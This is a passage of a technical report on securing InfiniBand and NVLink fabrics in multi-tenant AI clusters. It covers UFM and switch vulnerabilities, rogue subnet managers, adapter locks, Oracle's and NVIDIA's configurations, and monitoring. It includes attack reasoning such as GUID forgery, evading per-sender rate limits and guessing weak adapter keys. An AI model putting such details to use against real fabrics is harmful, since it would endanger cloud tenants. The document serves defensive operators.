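An attacker could exploit the 2024 flaw by sending a malformed request to UFM's Ethernet management interface, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-0130 Detail*. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2024-0130)* lists the fixed versions.

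Descriptions of CVE-2026-24170 are inconsistent about whether the attacker needs an account. stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Ent Auth Bypass* (2026) attributes the attack to an "authenticated user" but also states that it requires no privileges. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026) contains the same mismatch. It is safer to assume that no account is needed. The attacker must be on an adjacent network, such as the local network of UFM's management interface, which a cloud's tenants should not be able to reach.

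CVE-2026-24169 matters most where the operator gives limited UFM accounts to many people. *Low-Priv Auth Code Injection in NVIDIA UFM Enterprise Plugin API* (stack.watch, 2026) describes how someone with such an account could inject code through the plugin management interface. That person might then go from viewing the fabric to controlling it.

The two flaws that require an administrator account are less alarming, because a UFM administrator can already reconfigure the fabric. Stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Enterprise API command injection (CVE-2026-24167)* (2026) describes one in user management, and its *NVIDIA UFM Enterprise IBDiagnet API Command Injection (CVE-2026-24168)* (2026) describes the other, in the interface to a diagnostic tool. Both let the administrator run commands on the machine, which could expose its key files and logs. CVE-2026-24166 comes from a cryptographic key that is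 the same in every copy of the software. Someone with local access could use the key to extract information, according to stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Enterprise Hard-Coded Key in Session Mgmt Exposes Privileges* (2026).

At least one fix for CVE-2026-24170 was available before the vulnerability was disclosed in August. NVIDIA (2026) listed the fixed version, UFM 6.23.20-3, in a manual dated 23 March, so operators on that branch who updated promptly had up to five months' protection before the disclosure.

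### Ways in through a switch

NVIDIA lists OpenSM among the features of NVOS, its newer operating system for InfiniBand switches. Anyone who breaks into a switch that runs the master SM therefore also controls the SM. An attacker who breaks into a switch without an SM could still observe the traffic that passes through it.

| Flaw | Disclosed | Severity | What the attacker needs | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
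| CVE-2024-0101 | July 2024 | 7.5 | Network access to the switch | July 2024 update |
| CVE-2024-0113 | August 2024 | 7.5 | Access to the web interface | Mellanox OS 3.12.1002; LTS 3.11.2302 and 3.10.4500 |
| CVE-2025-33179 and CVE-2025-33180 | February 2026 | 8.0 | An account with low privileges | NVOS 25.02.2452, 25.02.4282 or 25.02.5030, depending on the switch |
| CVE-2025-33181 | February 2026 | 7.3 | An account with low privileges | The same versions |
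| CVE-2026-24185 | August 2026 | 7.1 | A risky login setting and an unchanged default password | NVOS 25.0.2.4438 or 25.0.2.6077, depending on the switch |

The older flaws affect Mellanox OS, which many InfiniBand switches run. CVE-2024-0101 could let an attacker crash a switch, according to Vulners, but not take control of it. CVE-2024-0113 is more useful for a takeover. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0113* (2024) describes how a specially written web address could reveal information and raise the attacker's privileges.

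The flaws from February 2026 are in NVUE, the interface for configuring NVOS. They let a low-privileged user run or inject commands, according to GCVE (2026), INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33180* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33181* (2026). Someone with an account meant for routine monitoring could therefore gain administrator access.

An attacker can exploit CVE-2026-24185 only if an administrator has accidentally enabled another way to log in while the switch is in a mode meant to accept only cryptographic keys, and nobody has replaced the default password, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-24185 Detail* (2026). Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24185* (2026) rates the attack as complex for this reason or a similar one. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists the fixed versions, one for GB300 systems and one for the newest generation of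 InfiniBand switches.

### Standby machines, backups and updates

In NVIDIA's runbook, operators install UFM as a high-availability pair. The second machine needs the right keys to take over, so breaking into it is nearly as useful to an intruder as breaking into the first. The intruder could change the second machine's settings and wait for a failover.

An attacker who has compromised the standby UFM machine might not have to wait for a serious fault to take control of the fabric. NVIDIA fixed a bug that made UFM fail over to the standby when it should have switched to another InfiniBand port on the active machine. An operator who patches and monitors only the active machine could therefore lose control of the fabric through the standby.

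Backups of the SM's configuration carry a similar risk. A stolen backup may contain a fixed M_Key or seed. An attacker could also alter a backup to add a port to a partition or weaken a setting, and the change would take effect when the operator restored it. An operator recovering from a break-in therefore needs a backup made before the intrusion.

A malicious software update would run with all the SM's powers, as would the third-party components inside UFM. One of these, a Python package called werkzeug, had a vulnerability that NVIDIA fixed in an update. But putting off updates is also risky. NVIDIA's release notes for UFM 6.23.11 list a fix for an SM that could hang while handling reports of wrong keys for congestion control, vendor diagnostics or fault notices. Before the fix, a hostile host might have been able to stop the SM by sending wrong keys until it hung, although this is an inference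 from the bug's description.

### Evidence of real attacks

The public records for these flaws report no attacks on real clusters. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026), that flaw was not on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in August 2026, and its estimated chance of exploitation was below 1%. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had also recorded no exploitation of the 2024 UFM flaw, according to *CVE-2024-0130*, or of CVE-2025-33179, according to GCVE.

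This is fairly weak evidence that operators are safe. CISA assessed CVE-2025-33179 only two days after it was disclosed. A record about one flaw also would not cover an intruder who used a stolen password, and a company that found such an intruder might not announce it.

### The NVLink subnet manager

Large AI clusters often use NVLink, a second network with an SM, to connect NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) within a server or rack. InfiniBand can connect the racks to each other.

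NVIDIA (2019), in a guide since updated for newer hardware, explains that fourth-generation NVLink switches share part of their chip design with its InfiniBand switches. The NVLink SM is a modified version of the InfiniBand SM. According to NVIDIA, it assigns LIDs and manages routes like the InfiniBand SM, and sends management datagrams through the same kind of Linux device files.

NVIDIA says the SM in a GB200 rack runs inside a program called NMX-Controller, on the processor of an NVLink switch. This is typically the first switch in the rack, according to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*. UFM and NMX-Controller are separate programs, so breaking into one should not automatically give an intruder the other, unless the two share passwords or an administrative network.

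Other software controls NMX-Controller through a programming interface. NVIDIA's *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation* shows that a client can read or replace the SM's configuration and create or delete partitions of GPUs. The operator can leave the connection unencrypted, encrypt it, or encrypt it and require the client to prove its identity with a certificate. Without the certificate requirement, a client identifies itself only by a name it chooses, so anyone who could reach the interface might be able to reconfigure the rack.

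The switch login matters too. NVIDIA's *NMX Manager (NMX-M) Documentation* gives "admin" as both the default username and password for switches, and recommends changing them.

NVLink partitions serve the same purpose as InfiniBand partitions, so GPUs in different partitions cannot communicate. By default, the software creates a partition that contains every GPU. An intruder who restored this default could put different tenants' GPUs back in the same partition. NVIDIA numbers the partitions from 1 to 32,766, which matches the number of ordinary InfiniBand partitions and suggests that NVLink also uses P_Keys.

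It is less clear whether NVLink devices check M_Keys. The shared design makes this plausible, but the NVLink SM is a modified version. Even if the devices do check them, an InfiniBand M_Key set in UFM would not protect a separate NVLink network. An operator should ask NVIDIA or test a rack before relying on M_Keys on the NVLink network.

In a single server with eight B200 GPUs, the SM can run on the server itself. A bare-metal tenant with administrator rights could control the SM but would gain little, because it manages only GPUs the tenant is already renting. The risk is greater when virtual machines from several customers share the server. In that case, NVIDIA recommends using a dedicated, trusted virtual machine to manage the NVLink switches and hide them from the customers.

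## Securing a fabric whose hosts are not trusted

Most of the attacks described so far begin with management packets sent from a server. An operator can block many of these attacks at that server, provided the block is somewhere the server's administrator cannot remove it.

### Permissions on the management device

Linux gives each InfiniBand port two device files, umad and issm, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Userspace MAD access*. A program opens umad to send and receive management datagrams, and opens issm to mark the port as running an SM.

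Normally only an administrator can open the umad files, so an ordinary user on a host cannot send SMPs. Most programs don't need these files, because they exchange data through queue pairs. Los Alamos removed this restriction so that one program could manage its multicast groups. A small helper program with administrator rights might have been safer, since it could have accepted only multicast requests from users and passed them to the SA. An operator who runs jobs in containers should also check that the umad files are not available inside them.

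File permissions do not restrict an administrator, who can change them. A bare-metal tenant can also install a different operating system with a modified driver. NVIDIA's management software for bare-metal clouds, the NCX Infra Controller (NICo), is therefore built on the principle that "The machine is untrustworthy" (NVIDIA, *Overview*). The adapter has to enforce any restriction on such a machine.

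### Locks in the adapter

#### The SMP firewall

An adapter's firmware normally passes some SMPs to the driver on the host. When the SMP firewall is on, the firmware handles all SMPs itself. It still responds to the SM, so the server can join the network as usual, and it passes the driver the few values the driver requires, such as the SM's LID. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Secure Host*, for ConnectX-3 adapters, describes this arrangement.

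The firewall stops the host from sending commands to other devices and from reading incoming SMPs, which might contain an M_Key.

But the firewall is a stored setting that NVIDIA's ordinary configuration tool can turn on or off. By itself, it would stop an administrator who started OpenSM by mistake but not a hostile tenant, who would switch it off.

#### Secure Host

NVIDIA's current manual, *Secure Host*, describes a lock that stops a host from updating its adapter's firmware or changing the adapter's stored settings. The operator turns the lock on by setting a 64-bit key in the adapter and restarting the driver, and it stays on until somebody enters the key. Adapters from ConnectX-4 onwards need no special firmware image to use the lock.

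The lock fails if a tenant can guess its key. The manual's example key, 22062011, looks like a date. If an operator chose a date as the key, a tenant could try every date in a century with about 36,500 guesses. NVIDIA mentions no limit on wrong attempts.

Entering the key is another risk, because technicians do this on the server itself, where software left by a tenant could presumably record it. It would be safer to erase the server first and to use a different key for each adapter.

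On ConnectX-3 adapters, the SMP firewall stays on while a technician has the lock open for maintenance. NVIDIA's earlier edition is inconsistent about whether a reboot closes the lock, so an operator with these adapters should check that the lock is closed after each repair.

#### Signed firmware

A tenant who could install modified firmware might remove the firewall. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update*, an adapter activates a new version only if it has a valid digital signature, matches the adapter's model, includes the same protection and is not on a list of forbidden versions. Without that list, a tenant might install an old version with a valid signature but a known flaw.

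NVIDIA's manual for version 4.18.1 of the tools lists setting GUIDs and changing stored settings among the operations that still work on an adapter with signed firmware. Signing alone therefore does not prevent GUID forgery or stop a tenant from turning off the SMP firewall. Some adapters also have a security type that permits the older flash commands, which can load unsigned firmware. Operators can check for this type in the security attributes that the firmware tool displays for each adapter.

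| Protection | What it stops | What it depends on | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Ordinary users sending management datagrams | A trustworthy administrator | Anything the administrator sends |
| SMP firewall | The host sending or receiving SMPs | The setting staying on | GMPs |
| Secure Host | The host changing firmware or stored settings | A secret key that is hard to guess | GMPs, and people who can reach the card |
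| Signed firmware | Modified firmware | Secure signing keys and sound firmware | Changes to GUIDs and stored settings |

NVIDIA's blog post on InfiniBand security says even root access to a server cannot override the network's keys, because the hardware enforces them. This holds for the checks in the server's own adapter only if root cannot replace the adapter's firmware or change its settings. A bare-metal cloud therefore needs the firewall, the lock and signed firmware together.

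### Oracle's GB200 clusters

Oracle rents out whole servers with NVIDIA's GB200 processors, and its customers have administrator rights over them. The servers use one network for storage and the Internet, InfiniBand for traffic between servers, and NVLink between processors. The measures described here protect the InfiniBand network.

Oracle found little public guidance detailed enough to follow. Its engineers joined the IBTA to read the specification, asked their hardware vendor about undocumented behaviour, and tested settings in a laboratory before automating them.

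Protection begins in the factory, where the manufacturing teams record the GUIDs of each rack's switches and adapters in Oracle's inventory during testing. Software in the region where the rack is installed combines this record with the planned cabling to produce the static topology file. The process also covers repairs, so nobody has to edit the file by hand when an adapter is replaced.

When Oracle prepares a server for a customer, it turns on the SMP firewall and locks the setting with what it calls a secure private key. The lock may be Secure Host, but Oracle does not name it. The adapter accepts only signed firmware. The server then joins the customer's partition and has only limited membership in the default partition.

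While the cluster is running, the SM gives every switch and adapter its own M_Key and replaces the keys daily. The SM has the highest election priority and an SM_Key, which matters more because a rogue SM could match the priority.

Oracle also limits the rate of management datagrams at the SM's adapter, with one limit for the whole fabric and limits on each sender's rate and burst size. Sensitive requests to the SA, such as requests for GUIDs, must include an SA_Key, which Oracle also changes regularly.

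This account comes from Oracle and includes no test results. It also omits the protection level, the lease period and the rate limits, so an outsider cannot tell how well the settings would work if the SM failed or was flooded with traffic.

#### One hostile tenant

Suppose an attacker rents server C and wants to reach another customer's server, A. If the attacker starts an SM on C, the adapter's firmware blocks the SM's outgoing SMPs, so the SM cannot discover even the nearest switch. The attacker cannot turn off this firewall without the operator's key, and the adapter rejects modified firmware because it has no valid signature.

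The attacker then tries to write A's GUID into C's adapter. If Oracle's lock works like Secure Host, this should fail too. But Oracle describes the topology file as its defence against forged GUIDs, so suppose the change succeeds. The SM then disables C's port, and A keeps working.

Next, the attacker looks for a way to send packets with A's P_Key. Even if a flaw in the firmware allowed this, the switch next to C would drop the packets and send a trap, which would alert Oracle's staff.

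The attacker can still send GMPs to the SM's machine. If the limits were 10,000 datagrams a second in total and 100 for each adapter, a tenant with 100 adapters could use the entire total without exceeding the limit on any adapter. Other tenants might then be left waiting for answers from the SA. Oracle does not mention a limit for each tenant.

Per-sender limits also depend on identifying the sender. NVIDIA's version identifies senders by their LIDs. NeVerMore shows that an attacker can change the LID of their own port with a management command, and doing so repeatedly might let them avoid the limit. The SMP firewall should prevent this by blocking the command.

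The M_Keys and SM_Key would matter if Oracle's software had failed to turn on C's firewall. C could then send SMPs, but the devices would drop and report those with the wrong key. The firewall protects the devices when the SM is down and their key protection might lapse, which is Oracle's stated reason for adding it. This account is an inference from Oracle's description, since nobody has published a test of it.

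### NVIDIA's settings compared

NVIDIA's runbook, written for NICo users, covers the same situation, a site where several tenants rent whole servers. NVIDIA also offers ready-made security profiles in UFM, which an administrator can apply with one click. The strictest is Secured Bare Metal Cloud. NVIDIA says the profiles cut the work from hours or days to minutes, and that InfiniBand's security features "remain underutilized" because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet.

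| Protection | Oracle | NVIDIA's guidelines | NVIDIA's runbook | Secured Bare Metal Cloud profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited default membership | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partitions on; membership not stated |
| M_Keys | One per device | One per port | One per port | Yes, from a random seed |
| Regular key changes | Daily | Daily | Not included | Not mentioned |
| SM_Key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
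| List of allowed SMs | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | A list of allowed GUIDs |
| Topology file | Yes | Defence in depth | Optional | Not mentioned |
| SMP firewall | Yes | Where relevant | Not included | Not mentioned |
| Restricted SA requests | Yes | Defence in depth | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on datagram rate | Yes | Limits on SA registrations | Limits on SA registrations | Yes |

The SMP firewall is the most important difference. It is set in each server's adapter, whereas UFM's profiles configure the SM, so an operator who selects the strictest profile probably still has to set the firewall on every host. The operator should also check whether the profile turns on the topology file.

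NVIDIA also describes tenants under these profiles as "cryptographically and logically separated". The word "cryptographically" is wrong, because InfiniBand's keys are plain access tokens and don't encrypt anything.

The runbook generates the SM_Key with a shell function that produces four numbers of 15 bits each, so the key has at most 60 random bits instead of 64. The function was not designed for generating secrets, and the real number of possible keys is probably far lower than 60 bits would allow. Linux has a source of random numbers that is suitable for secrets and just as easy to use.

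The access token that lets NICo control UFM is valid for ten years (315,360,000 seconds) in NVIDIA's example. Anyone who stole it could reassign ports to partitions until the operator revoked it. The runbook describes how to use certificates instead, which seems the better choice for a large site.

#### Official guidance

NIST, the US standards agency, published security guidance for high-performance computing in May 2026. The guidance adapts 60 general security controls to these systems, taking into account their need for speed (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). *NIST HPC Security Working Group* (Guo, 2024) outlines earlier work on a reference architecture that puts management in a separate zone from the computing servers.

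InfiniBand fits that architecture only partly. An operator can put the SM's machine and UFM's web interface in the management zone, but the SM's commands still have to cross the computing network. The keys and firewalls protect this shared part. NVIDIA's guidelines list the names and recommended values of those settings.

### The order of work

NVIDIA prefers operators to configure these settings before starting the SM. It lists, in order, partitions, the keys, the election settings and regular key changes, followed by the topology file and SMP firewall as extra layers.

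Where the hosts are not trusted, it seems better to start with the SM's machine and the adapters, because a tenant with an unlocked adapter could interfere with the later steps:

1. Replace the default passwords on UFM and the switches, and install security updates.
2. Update each adapter's firmware, check its GUIDs, turn on the SMP firewall and then lock the adapter. The lock has to come last because it blocks the other changes.
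3. Make every host a limited member of the default partition and give each tenant a partition.
4. Create the topology file from an independent inventory.
5. Set the M_Keys and the keys for other services, and give every SM the same SM_Key and allowed list.
6. Restrict SA requests and set rate limits, after testing both with real jobs.
7. Start regular key changes once the standby SM and the diagnostic tools can get the new keys.

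On a running cluster, an operator could introduce M_Keys at protection level 1 and move to level 2 once the diagnostic tools have the keys they need.

### What the protections cost

Partitions can break programs that worked before. Los Alamos tried them on a test cluster with eight computing servers and four servers that connected to storage, hoping to merge two networks and save on hardware. Each group of four computing servers had its own partition, and the storage servers belonged to both partitions.

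Coulter's slides show that the separation worked. The SA supplied a path between two servers in the same partition and none between servers in different ones. But a parallel job and a bandwidth test each needed an extra option to select the right P_Key. Without it, they probably used the first entry in the partition table, the default partition, where the computing servers were only limited members. A cloud provider would have to explain this to its customers or make sure their software chose the right entry.

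The SMP firewall blocks SMP-based diagnostic tools on the server, even if they have the correct M_Key, so technicians have to run them on the SM's machine or another exempt server. Any machine that might serve as a standby SM also needs to be exempt. A simple test of the firewall is to run a standard command that queries the SM's details, which should fail on every customer's server.

Secure Host slows firmware updates, since someone has to unlock each adapter first. Losing the key is much worse because, according to NVIDIA, no tool can recover it. A technician has to fit a jumper to the card, reboot the server, reload the firmware, remove the jumper, reboot again and set a new key. At 15 minutes per card, a cluster with 8,000 adapters would take 2,000 hours, about a year of work for one person. Operators therefore need a protected backup of these keys, stored separately from the M_Keys so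 that one theft does not expose both.

Without automation like Oracle's, the topology file and the standby SM's copy of the M_Keys also need regular upkeep.

### Monitoring

Traps for wrong M_Keys are more informative on a fabric with SMP firewalls, because customers' servers cannot send SMPs there. A wrong key should come only from the operator's own equipment, a server whose firewall is off, or a compromised switch. The most likely cause is a diagnostic tool using the previous day's key, which an operator can recognise if the traps start soon after the daily key change. Traps for wrong P_Keys also have innocent causes, such as the Linux connection fault that Bugge reported in 2018.

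An operator can also look for unexpected SMs. When a program opens the issm file, Linux sets a port flag that other devices can read. Comparing the flagged ports with the allowed list would reveal an OpenSM instance that a colleague had started on the wrong machine, but might miss an attacker's software, which need not set the flag. A moved GUID is easier to catch because the SM reports any mismatch with the topology file.

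#### Checking partitions every minute

NVIDIA's *Configuring InfiniBand Partitions* describes a monitor in NICo that compares UFM's partition lists with the tenants' current rentals, by default every 60 seconds. The monitor adds servers that are missing from their partitions and removes servers from partitions where they do not belong. It also raises an alert if a server has become a full member of the default partition.

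After a tenant leaves, NICo does not reassign the server until the monitor confirms that it is no longer in the old partition. This prevents a new tenant from inheriting access to the previous tenant's cluster.

A server added just after one of the monitor's checks could stay in the partition for about a minute, long enough to move 3 terabytes over a 400-gigabit link if it also had the necessary memory keys. Automatic repair might also hide an attack, so staff should investigate every unexpected member, even after the monitor has removed it. NVIDIA recommends investigating immediately.

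The monitor gets its information about the fabric from UFM, so an intruder who controlled UFM could presumably send the monitor a correct-looking list while the adapters held different P_Keys. An independent check would have to read the P_Key tables from the switches and adapters.

UFM's built-in security report has a similar limitation. According to NVIDIA's *Security Tab*, it checks the SM's and UFM's configuration files and the partition settings. It should therefore catch a key left at zero or a missing restriction, but it might miss a device that stored a value different from the configured one, as happened with the lease period at Los Alamos. Reading the settings back from a sample of devices would cover this case.

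#### The 2021 Air Force thesis

Ordinary network-monitoring programs capture little of the traffic on an InfiniBand network, because the adapter moves data without involving the operating system. In *InfiniBand Network Monitoring*, a US Air Force thesis, Hintze (2021) looked for a way to monitor the traffic these programs miss.

The tests used an adapter called BlueField, which contains its own small computer, and sent ordinary Internet-style traffic between two servers. Two programs, Wireshark and tcpdump, tried to capture every packet on the receiving server. In a separate test, the BlueField sent summaries of the traffic, known as flow records, to a third program, ntopng. The table shows the share of packets that each one missed:

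| Speed (gigabits per second) | Wireshark | tcpdump | ntopng |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 7.4% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 54.9% | 43.6% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 76.5% | 53.0% | 1.4% |
| 25 | 90.0% | 70.8% | 2.6% |

Capturing packets on the BlueField itself produced worse results. Even at 1 gigabit per second, the command-line version of Wireshark missed 66% of packets and tcpdump missed 99%.

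Hintze concludes that flow records could make it possible to monitor InfiniBand at full speed, but the evidence is limited. The tests stopped at 25 gigabits per second on 100-gigabit equipment, and current links are several times faster than that equipment. The tests also ran over Ethernet, using a version of remote memory access designed for it, and the monitored traffic was neither remote memory access nor SMPs. Flow records could help an operator notice that two servers had started exchanging unusual amounts of data, but the thesis has no evidence that they would reveal a rogue SM.

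Any of the three programs could keep up with management traffic, because there is very little of it. If an SM checks 1,000 switches every 10 seconds, with one request and one reply each, it produces about 0.4 megabits per second. The difficulty is getting a copy of the traffic, because the firmware handles most SMPs without passing them to the host.

An operator could record traffic by tapping the cable next to the subnet manager (SM), then look for commands that the SM had no reason to send. However, the recording would contain the M_Keys in plain text, so the monitoring machine would need as much protection as the machine running the SM.
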